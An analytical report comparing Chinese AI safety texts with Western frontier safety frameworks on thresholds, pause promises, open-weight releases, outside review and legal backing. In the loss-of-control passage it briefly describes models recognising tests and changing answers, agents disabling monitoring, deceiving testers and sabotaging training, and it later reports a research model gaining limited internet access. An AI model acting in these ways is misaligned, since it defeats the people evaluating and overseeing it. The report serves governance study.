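DeepSeek's V4 Pro became safer between April and August 2026, the same months in which the government issued its agent guidelines and Xi spoke about keeping AI under human control. The tests compared two versions of the model and do not show why it improved. DeepSeek's engineers may have responded to officials, to criticism from foreign testers or to business customers who wanted a reliable agent. They may also have found a better training method.

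The monitoring platform offers a slightly better comparison, because it covers DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and Tencent, which all signed the AIIA pledge in December 2024. Over the following year, the biology risk indices of the first three rose and then fell, while Tencent's rose steeply. The pledge may have influenced some of these companies, but it cannot by itself explain why their indices moved in different directions.

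Moonshot is a useful case because it did not sign. Kimi K3 had weak protection against cyber misuse in July 2026, and by November the company had reduced the cyber abilities of its successor, K3.1 Pro. The British and American results, the Frontier Security test and more official warnings in China all came between those dates. Records of when Moonshot decided on the change, and who had asked for it, would be much better evidence of the cause than more tests.

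## How the Chinese documents compare with Western frontier safety frameworks

The main Chinese texts now cover much the same frontier risks as the Western ones, and DeepSeek's policy is more detailed on open-weight models than most Western frameworks. Western companies generally explain their thresholds and decisions more fully, and some are legally required to publish a framework. But many of the triggers in Western frameworks are vague, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to hold back models that lacked adequate safeguards.

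In each of the four Western texts, a company describes its own rules. DeepSeek's policy is the only Chinese text of this kind, and DeepSeek has published only a summary of it.

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic listed version 3.4 of its safety policy, in force since July 8, as current. Meta's framework is in its second version. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August because a new model, Astra, was close to the framework's highest level for hacking. OpenAI still used the existing framework to rate Astra in September. The fullest comparison of these companies' frameworks, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* by the nonprofit SaferAI, covers the 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's.

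| Text | Main frontier risks | What calls for stronger safeguards | Most serious level | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC260, version 3.0 | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, among many others | A high grade for scenario, intelligence and scale of use | Strictest controls, but no rule to stop | Warning that people can remove safeguards, but no release rule |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, version 2.0 | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, loss of control | Crossing a yellow line | Suspend deployment, development or both | Full, staged or no release, depending on the zone |
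| DeepSeek, December 2026 | The same four | A comparison with other companies' models | No release if the remaining risk is unacceptable | Separate approval, with three tiers |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | A described ability, such as helping science graduates make a weapon | Planned safeguards, with delay promised only in some competitive situations | Protection against theft, but no rule on publication |
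| OpenAI, 2025 version | Biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | "High" capability | Halt development at "Critical" | No separate rule in SaferAI's account |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 version | Cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, automated AI research | A "Critical Capability Level" | Safeguards the company "may" use | No separate rule in SaferAI's account |
| Meta, version 2 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, loss of control | A substantial contribution to a catastrophic scenario | No deployment or further development without sufficient safeguards | Tests that assume attackers will retrain the model |

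### The risks they cover

The Chinese texts cover manipulation more consistently than the Western ones. DeepSeek, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI all include it. SaferAI found that only one of twelve companies, Google DeepMind, covered all four of manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons and automated AI research. Most companies did not explain why they had left a risk out.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for cyberattacks, although the company restricted its Mythos model in April because of the model's hacking skills. The policy says it covers only the catastrophic risks Anthropic gives the highest priority, and that other policies deal with the rest. Anthropic can therefore still restrict a model because of its hacking skills, but this policy does not specify how skilled the model would have to be.

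The texts approach loss of control differently. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* focuses on failures of two control mechanisms: people's ability to evaluate a model before deployment and their ability to monitor it afterwards. For example, a model might recognise a test and change its answers, or an agent might switch off a monitoring program. Meta chose these mechanisms because many different routes to catastrophe involve the failure of one or both.

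TC260 lists similar behaviour in version 3.0 of its framework, including deceiving testers and bypassing safeguards, but does not set a threshold for it. Anthropic asks whether a system that people rely on heavily could carry out sabotage, such as manipulating how a company trains its next model. Anthropic requires a fairly simple safety argument while a model is too weak to do much damage, and better evidence as the model becomes more capable.

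### How they set thresholds

A model crosses Anthropic's first biological threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with potentially catastrophic effects. A second threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the world's few hundred leading specialists.

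These descriptions are more precise than the Shanghai framework's phrase "lowering barriers", because testers know which people to recruit for a trial. Testers still have to decide what "significantly" means. If graduates complete 20% of the necessary steps alone and 35% with the model, reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

Meta uses numerical cut-offs to rate a model's hacking risk. Its testers give the model ten attempts at each of a set of simple challenges, such as breaking into one poorly defended machine. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category, Meta considers its risk moderate or lower. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and will not deploy it until testers have tried it on more realistic attacks. If the model completes even one attack on a simulated company network without setting off standard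 alarms, it gets a high rating. None of the three Chinese texts is known to contain a test with such a clear cut-off.

Even numerical thresholds can be hard to apply. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress, if automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If AI normally improves ninefold in a year by some measure, doubling the rate would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Researchers would have to measure that increase and separate the effect of AI from that of more staff and computing power. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and July 2026, and acknowledges that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

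The choice of baseline is at least as important. DeepSeek compares a new model with the best models available at the time, so its baseline rises as competitors release stronger ones. To assess the risk of new biological weapons, Anthropic compares a team that has the model with a team limited to the best AI of 2023. Meta considers what people could do without access to general-purpose AI, so neither of these baselines rises with each new release.

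Western companies also make allowances for what their competitors do. One condition for Meta's highest risk level is that a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a rival's model with the same ability could affect the rating. SaferAI found that in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both had clauses that let them judge their safeguards partly by what competitors were doing. Anthropic still allows such arguments, but if one plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, its board and an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the risk report.

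### What happens when a model reaches one

In most cases, the company adds safeguards and continues. Under OpenAI's framework, safeguards against misuse are meant to resist jailbreaks, detect harmful use and reserve sensitive abilities for vetted users. Anthropic promises at least the protections it calls ASL-3, which include filters that check requests and answers, payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks, and measures against theft of model weights.

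In September 2026, OpenAI classified Astra as the first model to reach Critical, its highest level, for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by strengthening its safeguards for release rather than withholding the model from everyone outside the company. These safeguards are not merely symbolic, since Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

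DeepSeek's rules for L2 models and the Shanghai framework's rules for yellow models also let a company continue with safeguards, but the Shanghai framework calls for suspension after a red result. TC260 does not specify when safeguards are no longer enough.

A threshold is of limited use without a measurable standard for how well safeguards must work. In 2025, SaferAI found no company that had set such a standard, for example a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Meta has since given an example for biology. A model that exceeds Meta's moderate level should respond safely to at least 80% of the dangerous requests in the BioTIER test, and to at least 40% when the tester uses jailbreaks.

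The 40% standard is low, since a model could give unsafe answers to 60 out of 100 disguised requests and still meet it. Meta calls the standard illustrative and may raise it for more capable models. But outsiders can at least see the standard and argue that it should be higher, which they cannot do with DeepSeek's unpublished safety margins.

### Promises to pause

Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It changed that promise in version 3.0 of its policy (Anthropic, 2026). The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do research on the most advanced models.

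In its current policy, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is under control. In the second, every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can already make that argument. Anthropic will then wait until it is at least as safe as they are.

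Neither promise applies if one careless competitor is close behind, which is also when the pressure to hurry would be greatest. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations, but this intention does not commit it to anything.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about such limits is better than keeping a promise the company would not follow. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points are reasonable. A promise that a company would break under pressure gives false reassurance, but removing it makes it easier for rivals, including Chinese ones, to argue that nobody else has agreed to stop.

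Western companies have recently paused training or releases when their frameworks did not clearly require it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company stopped training its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In late November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

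Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), nevertheless calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants companies to slow down enough to develop AI safely, and proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself.

DeepSeek promises not to release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, but the promise does not cover development. This protects the public from a model that criminals could misuse, but does less to address one that misbehaves inside the company during training. Of the three Chinese documents, only the Shanghai framework also calls for halting development, as OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks do. No company has publicly adopted the Shanghai framework in full.

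### Open weights

DeepSeek and Meta have the most useful company rules on open weights, probably because both have published strong models. Meta's test is more demanding than DeepSeek's in one respect, because before a possible open release its engineers train the model further in the dangerous field to estimate the most it could do. They also assume that attackers will retrain it to remove its safeguards.

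DeepSeek is known to test models without the hosted service's guardrails, but it is not known to retrain them to remove refusals. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents might therefore pass a test at DeepSeek but fail one at Meta, where engineers would remove the refusals before testing what the model knows.

Anthropic's policy treats model weights as something to protect from theft. This suits a company that sells access to closed models, but it offers little guidance to a developer deciding whether to publish weights. Google publishes the open-weight Gemma models as well as hosting its Gemini models, yet SaferAI's account of Google's framework includes no separate rule for publishing weights.

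### Outside assessors

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It must send a report to outside reviewers if the report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company. They see an almost complete version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their opinion within 30 days.

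These rules are strong but cover only a limited set of cases. The reviewers also can't stop a release, because Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the final decision. Amodei wants the law to go further and require independent evaluators to work inside companies, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun to do this voluntarily.

At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to approve a deployment, and outside experts take part "where appropriate". DeepSeek's ethics committee spreads responsibility more widely, but all its regular members work for the company.

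None of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study had promised in writing not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators. DeepSeek accepted this as a condition when it commissioned Concordia AI to test V4 Pro, though an agreement for one evaluation is weaker than a standing promise.

A framework also depends on the people in the company who apply it. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but the company said that the team still existed. A customer would have trouble finding out who was right, and would have similar trouble finding out how often DeepSeek's ethics committee meets.

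### Legal backing

The EU AI Act imposes legal obligations on developers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk. According to SaferAI, a developer can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. These obligations could also affect a Chinese company that offers such a model in Europe.

California's law SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models used only inside the company. The state can fine developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework. The fines give developers some reason to keep promises that were once voluntary, although $1 million is a small sum for the largest of them.

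It is still unclear what counts as a violation. A court could easily tell if a company broke a promise to block at least 80% of certain requests, but if the company had only promised to act "as appropriate", it would have to behave very badly before a court could be sure. The law may therefore encourage companies to make vaguer promises, unless it also sets minimum standards for what the promises contain.

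Companies can also separate their legal compliance documents from their more ambitious ones. Anthropic published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, and it uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its main policy. SaferAI found the main policy more comprehensive than the compliance framework. Weakening the main policy would not necessarily expose Anthropic to a fine.

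None of the three Chinese texts has comparable legal backing, although regulators could make parts of TC260's guidance binding through standards.

### A model that helps with a biological weapon

In a hypothetical case, a company has trained a model that can guide a biology graduate through most of the work of making a known, dangerous virus. The model has more knowledge of biology than any downloadable model but less than the best hosted ones. The company wants to offer it on a website in January and publish the weights in March.

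For the January launch, a company following Anthropic's policy would conclude that the model had crossed the first biological threshold, but could still launch it with ASL-3 protections. Filters would block questions about making the virus, though vetted vaccine researchers might get an exemption. OpenAI would probably rate the model High and require jailbreak resistance, monitoring and vetted access. Google DeepMind would choose from its list of possible safeguards if the model reached the company's threshold for weapons.

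Meta would rate the model high-risk and need strong evidence that the safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower. Testers could check for the safe-response rates in its example, 80% and 40%, but they would also have to cover the attacks most relevant to this virus.

DeepSeek would assess what the model can do, what it tends to do and whether the safeguards work. It would launch the hosted version only if it found the remaining risk acceptable. The L1 to L3 tiers would not apply in January because they govern only the weights. DeepSeek has not published how much help with a virus it would accept.

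Under the Shanghai framework, reviewers would first have to choose a zone for the model. If they thought the guardrails were strong enough and chose yellow, the company could launch with identity checks and special authorisation. But the model helps a graduate through most of the process, so the reviewers could conclude that it had lowered the barriers to a biological weapon and choose red. The company would then have to suspend the launch.

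TC260 would want the company to keep dangerous material out of the training data, run further tests and strengthen its safeguards, but no test result under its framework would require the company to cancel the launch. Chinese regulators could still hold back a public chatbot through the registration system, but their published test would not measure how much the model helps with the virus.

The company could probably launch in January under most of the texts, as long as its safeguards worked. Publishing the weights in March would be harder to justify, because people who download the model do not get the website's filters and can train away its refusals.

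Meta's engineers would have to assume that someone would do this. They could hardly reduce the risk to moderate with safeguards that an attacker can remove, so the company should keep the weights private. Under the Shanghai framework, it would also keep a red model's weights private. With a yellow model, the company would first have to consider how dangerous a modified copy might be, and could then limit access to vetted researchers or open the model in stages.

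DeepSeek would put the model in L2 for biology because it is stronger than any open model but weaker than the best hosted ones. The company would test it without guardrails and analyse how close it came to a red line. If the ethics committee then found the remaining risk unacceptable, DeepSeek would not publish the weights. If a competitor had published a model with better biology skills in February, DeepSeek's model would drop to L1 and need only a standard safety assessment. The virus would be just as dangerous, but DeepSeek would be relying on that assessment alone to catch the problem.

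Anthropic's policy does not directly address March. The company recommends that developers across the industry show that theft of their model weights would not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Publishing the weights would give criminals the same access, so a developer that followed this reasoning would keep them private, though it would be applying a rule written for theft to publication.

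SaferAI describes no specific rule for this decision at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Monitoring and vetted access, two of OpenAI's three aims, cannot work once anyone can download the model. TC260 recognises that people can remove an open model's safeguards, but does not tell the company whether to publish it. The three texts that deal directly with the March decision are therefore Meta's, DeepSeek's, and the joint text by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI.

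### How the Western frameworks score

SaferAI compared frameworks from twelve companies with practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It used 65 weighted criteria in four areas that counted equally: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. Researchers scored each company on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment). One researcher scored three of the areas and another scored governance. Two others then checked that the scoring was consistent across companies.

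Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. A framework combining the twelve companies' best answers to each criterion would have scored only 54%.

Some of the lowest scores were in areas most important for frontier risk. The median score for measures that would provide evidence against loss of control was 6%. Nearly every company scored zero for having a way to identify new kinds of risk. None defined its acceptable risk in terms of both the likelihood and severity of a disaster. OpenAI, for instance, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't specify what chance of that harm it would accept.

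Some frameworks became weaker. xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft but removed them from the final version, published in August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. The company also released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised to share evaluation results.

SaferAI based these scores only on what companies had written in their frameworks, so they do not show how safe each company is. A company that tests carefully but publishes little would score badly. A company could also score well with a threshold that is far too high, because the researchers checked only that a threshold existed, not whether it was sensible. SaferAI had a conflict of interest because it helped G42 write the framework that came third, but the study discloses this and publishes the reasoning behind every score.

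The results are also partly out of date. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and the first version of Meta's. Anthropic has since weakened its promise to pause but added regular risk reports and outside review, so its score could have risen or fallen. Meta's policy now covers loss of control and includes more detailed tests, which would probably raise its score.

SaferAI did not score any Chinese company, because none had published a framework at the time. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had promised one under the Seoul commitments but had not delivered it. The same was true of Mistral in France, Inflection AI in the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Alibaba and DeepSeek had made no such promise.

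The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more than frameworks, with 33 indicators in six areas by SaferAI's count. In late 2025, the index found no public framework for several companies. The Chinese companies it covered, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, were all on SaferAI's list of developers without one. The latest edition came out in July 2026, five months before DeepSeek's policy, so the F it gave DeepSeek for risk assessment does not reflect that policy.

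A Chinese developer that copied OpenAI's 2025 framework would be adopting a document that OpenAI wants to replace. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to document why a major training run is safe before continuing it. It describes a full safety case, the kind of structured argument used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal OpenAI has not yet reached.

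### State rules instead of company policies

The shortage of Chinese company frameworks may be less worrying because China relies more on state rules. A chatbot provider in China has to satisfy a regulator before it launches, regardless of its own policy. Anthropic could drop its main promise to stop by changing its policy, but a Chinese company cannot exempt itself from registration.

Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange in Singapore, told DIGITIMES that American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic release risk reports partly to support fundraising. Chinese companies had reasons to keep theirs private. The number of published documents is therefore a poor measure of how carefully companies in the two countries test their models.

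The argument is unconvincing because the state rules mostly deal with different harms. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes official control over AI as largely ideological, and the registration test fits that description because it focuses on political content and discrimination. The rules also exempt models that companies do not offer to the public, whereas California's law covers models used internally.

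In the virus case, a Chinese official could delay the website's launch in January and ask for more tests. This is a stronger power than California's, which is to fine a company after it breaks a promise. But the official would be using a system designed mainly for content, and in March no AI-specific rule would clearly require the company to ask for permission to publish the weights. DeepSeek's voluntary policy covers this decision, which the state has so far left to developers.
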